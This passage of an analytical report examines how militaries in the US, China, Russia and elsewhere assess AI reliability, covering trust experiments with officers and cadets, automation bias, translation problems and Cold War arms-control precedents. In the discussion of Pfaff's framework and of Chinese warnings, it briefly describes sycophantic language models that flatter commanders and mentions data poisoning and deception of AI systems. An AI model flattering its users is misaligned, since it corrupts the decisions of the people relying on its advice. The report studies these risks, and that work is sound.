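British law requires large companies to describe their principal risks, so their directors have to be more selective than American ones. If a British arms manufacturer listed AI errors among those risks, that would be slightly stronger evidence of concern than an American firm's warning, though directors might include AI simply because investors were asking about it.

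Anthropic's refusal is stronger evidence of a maker's doubts than these warnings are, because it put a large contract at risk, even if the company also had moral and commercial reasons. For listed firms, the accounts may be more informative than the warnings, because a manufacturer that set aside money for claims over faulty targeting software would reduce its own reported profit.

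## Surveys and experiments with soldiers and officers

Budgets and purchases are evidence of what institutions fear. To learn what users of AI systems think, researchers have questioned soldiers and officers or watched them work with an AI adviser. Most of these studies are about trust, which can mean believing that a system is reliable, being willing to use it, or relying on it when making a decision.

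Soldiers' belief in a system's reliability, their willingness to use it and their actual reliance on it can differ. A major might believe that a target recogniser is right 95% of the time and still refuse to use it for strikes, because nobody could be held responsible for the other 5%. Late in a long shift, the same major might approve its targets while barely checking them. Questionnaires can measure belief and willingness, though they often mix the two. To measure reliance, researchers have to observe what people do when a system gives them good and bad advice.

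### Trust among senior American officers

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran two survey experiments in October 2023 with officers at the Army and Navy war colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes the first. Each officer read either a baseline scenario or one of four others, in which AI made battlefield or strategic decisions under human or machine oversight. The officers then rated their trust and support from one to five.

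Trust was lowest for strategic decisions under machine oversight, at 18.8% below the baseline, and support for that use fell by 18.3%. But when a machine oversaw battlefield decisions, officers supported the technology significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to accept the kind of warfare their services are planning for, and that they may also think a doubtful weapon is better than none.

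*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports the second experiment, in which nearly 100 officers each judged nine imaginary AI technologies for a war against a peer enemy. Lushenko randomly varied nine features and put the trust ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change in the imaginary technology | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
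| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| The most civilian casualties instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |

The civilian figure is so large partly because Lushenko used a very wide range of casualties. The effect of regulation is more surprising. International rules don't make a machine more accurate, and officers already knew from the scenario how precise it was, yet regulation raised trust almost as much as precision did. The officers were probably rating both how acceptable the technology was and how well it would work. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

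Lushenko's definition of trust also changed between 2023 and 2026, from a belief that the technology would perform reliably to a decision to use it based on that belief. The officers only rated how much they trusted each technology, so their ratings could reflect the belief, the decision, or both.

The 2026 article presents its results as evidence about strategic decisions, but its scenario describes Army forces adopting a new technology. Lushenko had earlier presented the same findings in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute as evidence about partnering with machines on the battlefield. He argues that attitudes carry over from one level of war to another. That is hard to reconcile with his first experiment, in which trust depended on the level.

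Lushenko repeated the second experiment in November 2023 with nearly 500 officer cadets at American universities. The cadets trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate ones, particularly those that contributed most to the mission. Both groups read the same kind of information about accuracy, so the cadets were probably more tolerant of errors, not just more optimistic that errors would be rare.

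### Following advice in an aircraft-recognition task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured how people responded to a machine's advice. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five untimed practice rounds, they completed ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

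In most rounds, an adviser then gave an answer, and participants could keep or change theirs. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and its testing and training as either extensive or still under way. They randomised whether the advice was correct.

People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answers on its advice. The predicted rate of changing an answer was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. A description of thorough testing made people with above-average trust in AI noticeably more likely to follow its advice, but had less effect on those with below-average trust. Good test results may therefore do little to persuade an officer who distrusts AI in general.

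Changing an answer is not always automation bias (accepting a machine's output when one should question it). Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, and guessing would have scored about 50%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a supposedly well-tested system.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The results separate belief, willingness and reliance better than Lushenko's do.

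| Measure | West Point cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Belief: AI is more accurate than humans (percentage agreeing minus percentage disagreeing) | −6.9 | +26.6 |
| Willingness: interested in using AI in daily life (same measure) | Just over +50 | Just over +50 |
| Reliance: predicted chance of changing an answer to follow wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two groups were about equally interested in using AI, but the cadets had less faith in its accuracy and followed its mistakes less than half as often. The cadets' doubts may not explain this difference. Once Kahn and colleagues controlled for group, a score for general attitudes to AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. However, that score also covers excitement and ethical worries, so it is only a rough measure of belief in AI's reliability.

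Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in decision-making and AI may explain the difference, but they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with 52% for the civilians, although the statistical model adjusts for this. The surveys were three years apart, and ChatGPT was released in between. The comparison is also based on only 20 cases of cadets following wrong advice.

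The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But in the experiment, advisers described this way were wrong as often as the others, which the cadets could not have known. In service, relying more on tested advisers would make sense only if the tests were honest and covered the conditions the cadets faced.

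Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct advice from a machine, occurred in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians'. These figures are probably much too high. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 trials, close to the 516 the paper reports. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the cadet's first answer in only about half of these trials. The count therefore appears to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would be counted as having rejected the advice.

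The problem does not affect the finding on wrong advice in the same way, because cadets counted as misled only if they changed a correct answer. The experiment could not measure the other kind of automation bias, in which people fail to act because the machine gives no warning. That kind may matter more to a crew watching for missiles.

### Israeli and European personnel

Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, drew attention to a much larger military experiment. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested how a replica of a real AI system for choosing targets affected the decisions of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike might cause heavy collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced the aversion and encouraged people to consider the recommendations more carefully.

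This seems to contradict the Israeli officers who told *+972* about hurried checks on Lavender's targets, but both accounts could be true. People may be more careful in a study than when a headquarters is demanding targets, and a force can require its analysts to accept a program they would otherwise distrust. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think that the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

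Refusing a machine's advice can also be the right decision. If a recommended target is wrong, an officer who refuses it prevents a bad strike, and an explanation that persuades the officer to accept it does harm. A force that adds explanations should therefore check whether they help staff tell good recommendations from bad ones, as well as whether they raise acceptance.

European studies deal more with willingness to rely on AI. For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 officers on Finland's general staff course in 2023 and 2025, asking whether they could rely directly on an AI system's picture of the battlefield. Many said they could, but only if the system had passed enough tests, had proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they could understand. These answers are about future behaviour, and an officer who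 gives them may still skip the checks when busy.

By autumn 2025 the Finnish officers had become much less willing to restrict AI to routine tasks. Some argued that such limits would give an adversary the advantage, which is a reason to use AI even if one's opinion of its reliability has not changed.

Pathfinder International's *Military medics trial AI to support battlefield decision-making* reports that British and American defence scientists ran trials in October 2025 that examined military medics' willingness to rely on AI when sorting casualties. Lushenko also cites research on senior British officers as a sign that attitudes are similar across countries. But judging by its title, that research was about a different subject, human augmentation, which means enhancing people's abilities.

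None of these experiments tested serving personnel from China, Russia or India. Horowitz and Kahn's Chinese and Russian participants were urban civilians, whose answers cannot show how a PLA brigade commander or a Russian drone operator would behave. PLA authors complain that officers lack AI skills, but these complaints do not show how often those officers would follow a wrong recommendation.

### Civilians, cadets and commanders under fire

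Horowitz and Kahn defended using civilians by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. The later comparison with West Point cadets, by two of the same researchers, counts against that assumption, because the civilians showed more than twice as much automation bias as the cadets.

Cadets are imperfect substitutes for commanders too. They were about 22 years old and received a bonus worth 0.1% of their course marks for taking part. A commander may be expecting another attack after sleeping for three hours and losing soldiers that morning. Lushenko acknowledges that his own survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

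The advice in the aircraft experiment was also wrong far more often than advice from most systems that pass their tests would be. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. This fits Prokofiev's warning about accurate machines. Ten rounds in which half the advice is wrong would hardly build the trust that consistent accuracy does, so the experiment may underestimate automation bias among experienced users.

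The effect of combat is hard to predict because pressure can lead people to accept a system's errors or to reject its correct outputs. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 accepted a wrong classification. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and shot it down. A written scenario is unlikely to show which mistake a frightened crew would make.

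An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that such systems also increase the number and speed of attacks. A survey that presents one decision at a time does not capture this effect. An analyst who wrongly approves 1% of targets will, on average, make one bad approval every five days when checking 20 targets a day, but five a day when checking 500.

Commanders also work within procedures and teams. Kahn and colleagues warn that standing orders could tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, and the resulting errors would come from the orders, not from anyone's bias. Another Modern War Institute article describes flight crews who, when given wrong automated cues, followed them more often than crews with paper checklists did and talked less with one another before deciding. Researchers who test one person at a time would miss this change in how crews talk.

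### Pfaff's case for looking beyond the model

The last two examples support an argument by Anthony Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) writes that armed forces focus too much on whether a model is reliable and too little on how well people and machines work together in a particular environment. He calls the latter "cognitive fit".

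Pfaff accepts reliability as a suitable standard for software that identifies vehicles, because someone can in principle check each answer and retrain the model. He thinks the standard is much less useful when AI writes a plan or predicts what an enemy intends, because nobody can know in advance whether the output is correct. Even the outcome may not show whether a plan was sound, since the best available plan may still fail and a plan based on a false pattern in the data may succeed.

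Prokofiev's second argument draws on *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* by John Zerilli and colleagues, who also think greater reliability can make AI more dangerous. If a model makes 10 errors in 100 cases and an alert operator catches eight, two get through. A better model might make only three errors, but all three get through if the operator has stopped checking.

The example partly supports Pfaff. Testing the model alone would have led a buyer to choose the worse combination of model and operator. But the buyer still needs the model's error rate to work out how the combination performs. A third model that made one error in 100 would be the safest, even with an operator who never checked. The aircraft experiment also fits his argument, since cadets and civilians received equally unreliable advice but made different numbers of mistakes.

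Pfaff proposes that commanders judge fit by asking three questions each time they go through a cycle of decisions:

- Does the system present relevant information accurately and clearly, without burdening its users too much?
- Do the people and machines together produce plausible explanations that suit the situation?
- Do those explanations lead to timely decisions, and does feedback correct the system's mistakes?

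The first question already includes reliability. Even a plan for an uncertain future contains claims that testers can check, such as the weight a bridge can carry or the distance to a fuel depot. If a model often gets these wrong, good teamwork may limit the damage but will not make its advice sound.

A language model could satisfy the second question with a plausible explanation for a false conclusion, and a sycophantic model will give the explanation its commander already prefers. Pfaff also wants "cognitive resonance" between users and machine outputs, which a flattering model might appear to supply. He sets no scores or thresholds for fit, so a test office would struggle to reject a system for poor fit.

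The third question depends on feedback, which a commander may not get in time. A headquarters can learn from a hundred supply plans, but it may get only one chance at a decision to strike first in a crisis, which is a strong reason to test a system before relying on it for such a decision.

Pfaff's approach therefore adds to the question of reliability without replacing it. He compares a fighting force to a predator, which needs to catch only enough prey to survive. But catching enough still requires a certain success rate, and a force would need to know whether its people and machines could achieve that rate together.

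## Where the militaries agree and where they differ

Writers in China and Russia share Pfaff's concern about how people and machines work together, and they describe most of the same failures as American engineers. The table below compares the evidence by country. Each cell gives the cause that writers name, their remedy, and how strong the evidence is that the concern exists in that country. The evidence is strong if a binding rule, a purchase request, or a test or accident record deals with the failure. It is moderate if an official guide or a review of many articles does, weak if only a few authors do, and mixed if the sources conflict.

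| Failure | China | Russia | United States | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Little combat data, unrealistic exercises; simulations and learning from small samples (moderate) | Poorly chosen training data; realistic tests (weak) | Use outside tested conditions; monitoring and new reviews (strong) | Britain: a move to a new setting; fresh tests of performance limits (strong) |
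| Deception and jamming | Decoys, false images, interference; software to detect and resist them (strong) | Enemy action, electronic warfare; protection against intruders (weak) | Decoys, altered images, jamming; realistic tests and searches for weak points (strong) | No clear example |
| Data poisoning | Enemy tampering; stronger network security (moderate) | Enemy action; a standard list of threats (weak) | Attack or carelessness; data checks and a security framework (strong) | No clear example |
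| Opaque models | Neural networks; a commander who makes the decision (moderate) | Neural networks; operators who can learn why a system acted (weak) | Complex models; clear displays and tests that alter the input (strong) | NATO, India: no cause stated; explainability or transparency as a principle (moderate) |
| Automation bias | Plans that look nearly perfect; the commander as a last check (moderate) | Accurate machines that make users careless; wargames (weak) | Haste and too much trust; more operator control and tests with ordinary crews (strong) | Israel: officers described hurried checks, but an experiment found distrust (mixed) |
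| Language-model errors | Training methods and human feedback; research to reduce false statements (moderate) | No clear example | Unreliable output; test methods still missing (moderate) | Romania: three officers discuss hallucination (weak) |
| Escalation and unforeseen interaction | Loss of control, over-reliance; commanders who control key thresholds (mixed) | Swarms that react to each other; wargames and simulations (weak) | Interaction between systems; unscripted exercises (moderate) | No clear example |

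The American grades are high partly because the United States publishes its rules and test results. Outsiders can read few Russian articles, which partly explains the low Russian grades. These grades therefore do not show that Russian officers are unconcerned.

### Shared names and different causes

The militaries agree most about which failures to name. Chinese, Russian and American writers all describe the first five failures in the table. Takagi saw a resemblance between Chinese and American concerns after reviewing more than 370 *PLA Daily* articles, but the review has no matching sample of American articles. Bresnick also sees similarities but makes no systematic comparison, and warns that it is difficult to establish where each military stands on AI, "let alone conduct a direct comparison between the two".

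According to Bresnick, the PLA appears to share American forces' problems with protecting networks, keeping communications working in an intense war, and building AI that people can trust. It may have more trouble than American forces with collecting and managing data, making advanced sensors, setting standards, and testing.

The two militaries attribute distribution shift to different causes. Chinese authors blame poor training data, which they trace to China's long peace and unrealistic exercises, whereas American rules mostly guard against a commander using a weapon in untested conditions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* reported that developers in both countries struggle to get accurate data, but that the PLA may feel the problem more because it lacks combat experience. Chinese engineers therefore want more data, or methods that need less of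 it, while the Pentagon relies more on limiting use and retesting when conditions change.

Writers in both countries agree more closely about data poisoning, which they blame on enemies and want to counter by protecting the data. Some authors in Bresnick's sample recommend blockchain, which keeps linked records in many places so that an intruder who changes one copy cannot change them all. Others recommend "zero-trust" networks, which check every user and device instead of trusting those already inside. The main difference is that the Pentagon's testing manual also covers data that a force corrupts through its own carelessness.

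Writers in all three countries want people to keep control of important decisions, but for different reasons. *PLA Daily* mostly argues that only a person can bear responsibility, while Burenok doubted that machines could cope with unfamiliar situations. The PLA may also have a political reason. Metcalf points out in *The PRC considers military AI ethics* that the Communist Party controls the PLA directly, which sets it apart from other militaries. "Human control" in a Chinese text could partly mean control by the Party, although Lim found that *PLA Daily* seldom makes that argument.

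Writers can also misunderstand another country's remedy. *A comparative analysis of the United States and China's experience*, from a Russian university's journal, states that American military doctrine rules out fully autonomous weapons, but Directive 3000.09 allows senior officials to approve them. Anyone who relied on the article would misjudge how much the two countries' rules differ.

### What Chinese and Russian writers expect from AI

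Puranen and Kukkola, of Finland's National Defence University, made one of the few direct comparisons of Chinese and Russian military writing on AI. They collected journal articles, books and newspaper pieces from January 2014 to October 2024, and grouped what the texts said about AI into themes. From these themes they derived "core assumptions", the beliefs that underlie a country's idea of warfare. They found seven in Russian writing and six in Chinese writing, which correspond roughly as follows.

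| Subject | Russian assumptions | Chinese assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Command | AI will improve command and control | AI will transform the networks that link sensors, commanders and weapons |
| Weapons | Robots will do more of the fighting | Unmanned and autonomous weapons will spread |
| Information | Information superiority is central | War will extend into people's minds, and superior intelligence will decide it |
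| Military power | AI will change it in kind | AI will change it in kind |
| No close counterpart | AI offers a cheap answer to a stronger rival; it affects nuclear deterrence; a great power's sovereignty depends on information technology | AI will change how armies organise themselves; war will blur into peacetime competition |

Puranen and Kukkola conclude that Russian and Chinese views are quite close but do not amount to a shared paradigm, meaning a common understanding of what war is like and how to win it. Russian writers expect AI to support commanders, while many Chinese writers expect people and machines to form a "hybrid intelligence". Russian writers also tend to see AI more as a threat, and Chinese writers more as a chance to overtake the United States.

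The comparison covers AI's role in war, not its failures, so it cannot show that Chinese and Russian officers fear the same malfunctions. It does suggest that a given malfunction could matter more to one force than the other. A model that flatters its user would be a nuisance to a Russian commander who consults it occasionally, but could spoil every stage of planning in a headquarters that had merged human and machine judgement.

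The bibliography also includes a 2023 article by Durnev, Guseva and Kladukhin on the need to assess the risks of AI, published in the journal of the academy that Burenok heads. There is therefore probably more Russian military writing on the subject than the few texts that outsiders usually discuss.

Both groups of writers worry about escalation, but for different reasons. Some authors in Bresnick's sample fear that unreliable weapons could start a war. The Russian writers whom Puranen and Kukkola cite are more worried about AI that works well, because it could help an enemy find and destroy nuclear forces or kill the leaders who command them. Better testing would reduce the danger of a malfunction, but it could make such attacks more practical.

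Pang Hongliang, of China's National Defence University, expects robotic forces to make escalation easier to manage, since great powers might fight limited wars with robots at sea or in deserts, away from civilians. But Pang also thinks cheaper wars will make leaders more willing to use force. So even within China, writers disagree about whether autonomous weapons would make a crisis harder to control.

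### The fear of falling behind

The militaries' priorities differ least on speed. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University, examined 140 articles published between 1988 and 2022 with both "intelligent" and "military" in their Chinese titles. Nearly all call for China to move quickly, and many express anxiety about American progress, though a few urge caution. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, for example, warn that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

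The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy also treats delay as the greater danger. According to Puranen and Kukkola, Russian scholars acknowledge the risk of an arms race but regard military AI as essential, because falling behind would threaten Russia's security and sovereignty. Even the writers in Bresnick's sample who worry about AI appear to favour developing it.

The Lancaster sample probably exaggerates the enthusiasm, since writers who put "intelligent" and "military" in a title are likely to be advocates. Bresnick found that 59 of 130 articles discussed obstacles. But a writer can take failure seriously and still think losing a war would be worse. The Lancaster study warns that a race between states could lead them to shorten testing and field weapons they do not fully understand.

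It is harder to tell how militaries rank the failures themselves. Probasco and colleagues describe PLA requests for protection against deception but none for more explainable models. The American directive focuses mainly on preventing attacks on the wrong target. No comparable Russian purchases or rules are public, so comparing all three militaries' rankings would be guesswork.

### Three explanations for the agreement

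The simplest explanation for the agreement is that the technology fails in similar ways everywhere. A neural network trained without images of snow has the same weakness in China as in Alaska. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, support this with a public database of AI incidents, drawn mainly from news reports. Of 126 incidents, they judged 72 to be related to reliability, and 29 of those involved deaths or injuries. The typical causes they list include prediction errors (often due to distribution shift), poor data, bias and adversarial attacks, and much the same causes appear in military writing.

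But many authors describe failures that their own forces have had little chance to observe. Prokofiev starts from the premise that research on critical autonomous systems still draws on little experience of using them. Puranen and Kukkola call AI "mostly an emerging and imaginary element" of the war in Ukraine. If so, these authors must have learned about many of the failures by reading.

Much of what Chinese authors read is American or about America. In the Lancaster study, 90 of the 140 Chinese articles mention the United States, and the articles name it more often than all other countries combined. The study's examples mostly show Chinese authors following American strategies, weapons and research programmes. The counts do not show that they also took their worries about reliability from American writers.

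In a Russian article, Nikolaev and Abramov cite the paper by Hong and colleagues at Virginia Tech when they describe the structure of an AI system. That paper proposes a framework with five components, each of which has a counterpart among the five stages of the Russian method.

| Hong and colleagues' components | Nikolaev and Abramov's stages |
|---|---|
| Structure of the system | 1. Map the system's parts |
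| Analysis of failure causes | 2. List the risk factors |
| Metrics of reliability | 3. Choose indicators |
| Test planning | 4. Test the system |
| Reliability assessment | 5. Calculate the result |

The American framework may draw partly on Pentagon testing. Laura Freeman, who co-wrote it, was formerly an assistant director at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, according to SERC's *Dr. Laura Freeman*. A CV on Virginia Tech's website shows that she held the post from 2014 to 2019, in the division that evaluates operational tests. Two Russian military lecturers could therefore have picked up ideas from the American test community without reading a Pentagon document.

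This is suggestive, but any reliability engineer might choose the same five steps. Nikolaev and Abramov cite the paper for the system's structure, not for their sequence of stages. Seven of their eleven references are Russian, and only one of the other four is American. They take their formulas for linked parts from Russian textbooks. Their own addition is to list enemy action as a risk to all four parts of the system, including its staff.

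Writers in other countries also read some of the same sources. A Polish-language article on AI in the armed forces, by Zatrochova, Lisnik and colleagues, cites Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in its first footnote. But Wang and colleagues found that PLA journals contain little about escalation and several other dangers that Western authors routinely discuss, which is evidence against simple copying. An author who copied a Western list would probably have included some of these dangers. This argument is weaker for engineers, who may read only the technical part of the Western literature.

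Authors may write partly for foreign readers, to reassure them or to put pressure on a rival. This would explain official statements better than journal articles. *PLA Watch #18* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026) reports an increase in PLA commentary on American wartime use of AI. Such commentary could embarrass Washington whether or not the commentators feared similar errors in Chinese systems. The journal articles Bresnick reviewed are in Chinese and address Chinese specialists. Naval academy experts who complain that some military data exists only on paper are unlikely to be writing to influence foreigners.

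The explanations can all be partly true. An engineer may learn about adversarial examples from an American paper and then find the same weakness in a Chinese model. The same failures probably keep appearing because of the technology itself, and authors knew of them before their forces had much experience because they had read foreign research. This reading seems to matter more in the Russian engineering articles than in the Chinese complaints about data, many of which concern China's own circumstances.

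Chinese warnings about language models grew after ChatGPT appeared, and by 2026 *PLA Daily* was warning that the models' flattery could create "information cocoons", the South China Morning Post reported. Timing alone does not show whether Chinese authors saw this behaviour in Chinese models or read about it in foreign research, because both became available at about the same time.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

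Citations would help show whether Chinese warnings about adversarial examples were borrowed from American work, but only if the citation rate were compared with that of Chinese articles on military AI in general. Suppose 40 of 50 Chinese articles with such warnings cite American work. This would suggest borrowing only if the general rate were lower than 80%. Copied mistakes would be better evidence, because two authors are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently.

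Test and accident records would be the best evidence for the technological explanation. If Chinese testers had recorded a failure before Chinese journals began citing foreign research on it, borrowing could not explain the record. Most of these records are secret, but as a partial substitute, researchers could compare when a concern spreads in the journals with when Chinese units first use the system it relates to.

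Researchers could test whether authors write for foreigners by comparing an official text in its original language with the English version. A warning that appears only in English is probably meant for readers abroad. The PLA's internal journals would be even more useful, if outsiders could obtain them.

Researchers could already make a fairer comparison from public sources by running equivalent searches of Chinese, Russian and American engineering and strategy journals for the same years. For each article, they would record the failure, cause, remedy and priority. This would show how much of the apparent agreement comes from comparing different kinds of document, though it would not prove why the authors agree.

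### One word for safety and security

Translation makes the comparison harder. The Chinese word *anquan* and the Russian word *bezopasnost* each cover both "safety" and "security". In English, "safety" usually means protection from accidents, and "security" protection from enemies. A translator has to choose between them, and the choice can make a worry about hackers read as a worry about malfunctions.

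For example, the journal that published Prokofiev's article also published Masloboev and Tsygichko (2025) on the influence of AI on geopolitics and *bezopasnost*, which in that context surely means "security". The journal printed their article under a section heading that uses the same Russian word and translated the heading as "Safety in Emergency Situations".

Other technical words cause similar trouble. The English reference list in Nikolaev and Abramov's article includes a Russian work on "sustainable" machine learning, but the Russian adjective can also mean "robust", which is almost certainly the intended sense. Anyone searching the English references for work on robustness would miss it.

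Bresnick, writing in English, reports that some Chinese authors expect configuration errors to create "security risks". A configuration error is an accident, though an enemy might exploit it. If the original word was *anquan*, "safety risks" would be an equally good translation and would make the sentence read more like an American warning about malfunctions.

Translation choices can create false agreement. Suppose 100 Chinese articles discuss AI and *anquan*, of which 70 are about enemy intrusion and 30 about accidents. A translator who writes "safety" throughout makes all 100 appear to share an American engineer's concern about accidents, while one who writes "security" throughout hides the 30 that do.

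English usage is not entirely consistent either. Hong and colleagues treat security as separate from reliability, yet they include adversarial attacks among the causes of unreliability. Comparing the causes of failures is therefore safer than comparing the terms authors use for them. Chinese and Russian authors can make their meaning clear by adding a word, as in the Russian for "information security". If they do not, translators should print the original term beside the English one so that readers can judge its meaning.

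## Whether shared concerns have led to talks or rules

Chinese, Russian and American writers name many of the same AI failures, though they often blame different causes. Governments could in principle build on even that limited agreement. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly acted on two technical concerns that both had reason to share.

### Nuclear locks and warship collisions

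A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. In 1960, members of Congress who toured NATO bases found American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft, guarded by little more than a lone American sentry. President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for such weapons in June 1962. The United States was worried about who controlled its own weapons, and its engineers had a remedy before anyone discussed it with the Soviet Union.

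An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been just as deadly to Americans as an authorised one, so American officials had reason to want locks on Soviet nuclear weapons too. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, explained the purpose of the American locks, but not their design, in a public speech, partly so that Moscow would hear about them. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, but the speech may have made little difference, because Soviet leaders had always been anxious to stop officers from launching without permission.

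American officials refused some later requests. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that the Clinton administration declined to share the technology with China in the early 1990s, and the Bush administration later declined to share it with Pakistan. In both cases, some officials feared sharing it would reveal too much about American weapons. Pakistanis suspected that an American device might contain a hidden "kill switch".

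The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) that such differences depend partly on how complex the technology is. Governments can share a simple idea in a speech, but engineers have to work together to pass on the know-how behind complex safety technology, which takes more trust and exposes more secrets. AI testing methods are probably closer to the complex kind. Chinese authors who worry about back doors would also have the same reason as Pakistan to distrust American testing software, though they could read a written method without running any American code.

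The second Cold War worry was collisions at sea. American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely in the 1960s that some collided. In May 1967, the American destroyer USS *Walker* collided with two Soviet ships on successive days in the Sea of Japan. Both navies had experienced the danger themselves and could understand it without knowing each other's secrets. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970 as relations improved. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

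The agreement required captains to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions and banned them from simulating attacks on the other side's ships. The navies gave notice of exercises that might endanger shipping, exchanged information about collisions and met every year to discuss complaints. They did not have to disclose how their ships or weapons worked, and a captain could check compliance by watching the other ship. The meetings continued through the hostility of the early 1980s.

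The agreement was less useful when collisions were intentional. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to sail there.

In both cases, technical concerns came before the political will to act on them. A crisis shortened the delay over the locks, but the 1972 agreement came five years after the *Walker* collisions. The two sides did not have to agree on why things went wrong in either case. A captain who blamed reckless Soviet seamanship could follow the same collision rules as a captain who blamed American provocation.

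### Declarations on military AI

Governments have issued several declarations on military AI since 2023, none of them legally binding. The United States wrote the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The Netherlands and South Korea led the first summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

| Declaration | Who joined | Who stayed out | Wording on testing or reliability |
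|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite, and India | Using AI without enough testing may cause harm; adopting it too late may bring a military disadvantage |
| Political Declaration, final text of November 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, including Britain and Japan | China, Russia, India | Rigorous testing within well-defined uses; monitoring of systems that keep learning; training to reduce automation bias |
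| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States, Britain and Japan | China, Russia, India | Safeguards against malfunctions; work on confidence-building measures |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending, including Britain, France and South Korea | The United States and China, among others | Risk assessments, robust testing and training |

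A confidence-building measure is a step short of arms control that reduces misunderstanding, such as notifying a rival of an accident.

The Political Declaration has the most detailed wording on reliability. It also asks states to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this resembles the Pentagon's directive and ethical principles. The first version, from February 2023, asked states to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, but the final text omitted this request.

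The Hague text is the only one of the four that both China and the United States joined. It is also the vaguest, and a government could endorse it without changing any of its tests. It gives equal weight to the danger of adopting AI too slowly, which both militaries already feared.

Support for the REAIM texts then declined. The organisers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026, as SIPRI notes, and neither the United States nor China joined its declaration. Military writers still worried about AI, however. The Pentagon published its testing manual and guidebooks between the second and third summits, and *PLA Daily* kept publishing articles about AI and data quality. A loss of interest in reliability therefore cannot easily explain the decline. The later texts were more demanding than the first, which may have deterred some governments.

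### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, with the White House and State Department leading for the United States and the foreign ministry for China. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. They issued no joint statement, and neither side announced any agreement on testing.

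Biden and Xi achieved more in Lima that November. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for prudence in developing military AI. The statement does not define human control, provide for any checks or mention reliability. Both governments could also agree to it without giving up much, since American policy had required human involvement in nuclear decisions since at least 2022 and there is no public evidence that China planned to do without it.

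President Trump and Xi agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to launch a new round of talks. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described it in advance as the first AI dialogue of Trump's administration. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), it took place that September within the two countries' trade consultations. This was an unusual setting for discussing AI risk, and it gave finance and commerce officials the leading role.

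On 26 September, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) set out the results of Xi's visit to Washington. They included a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" (the administration's term for AI) and a channel for reporting incidents. The document is an American summary, not a treaty. Shortly before it appeared, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) said that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

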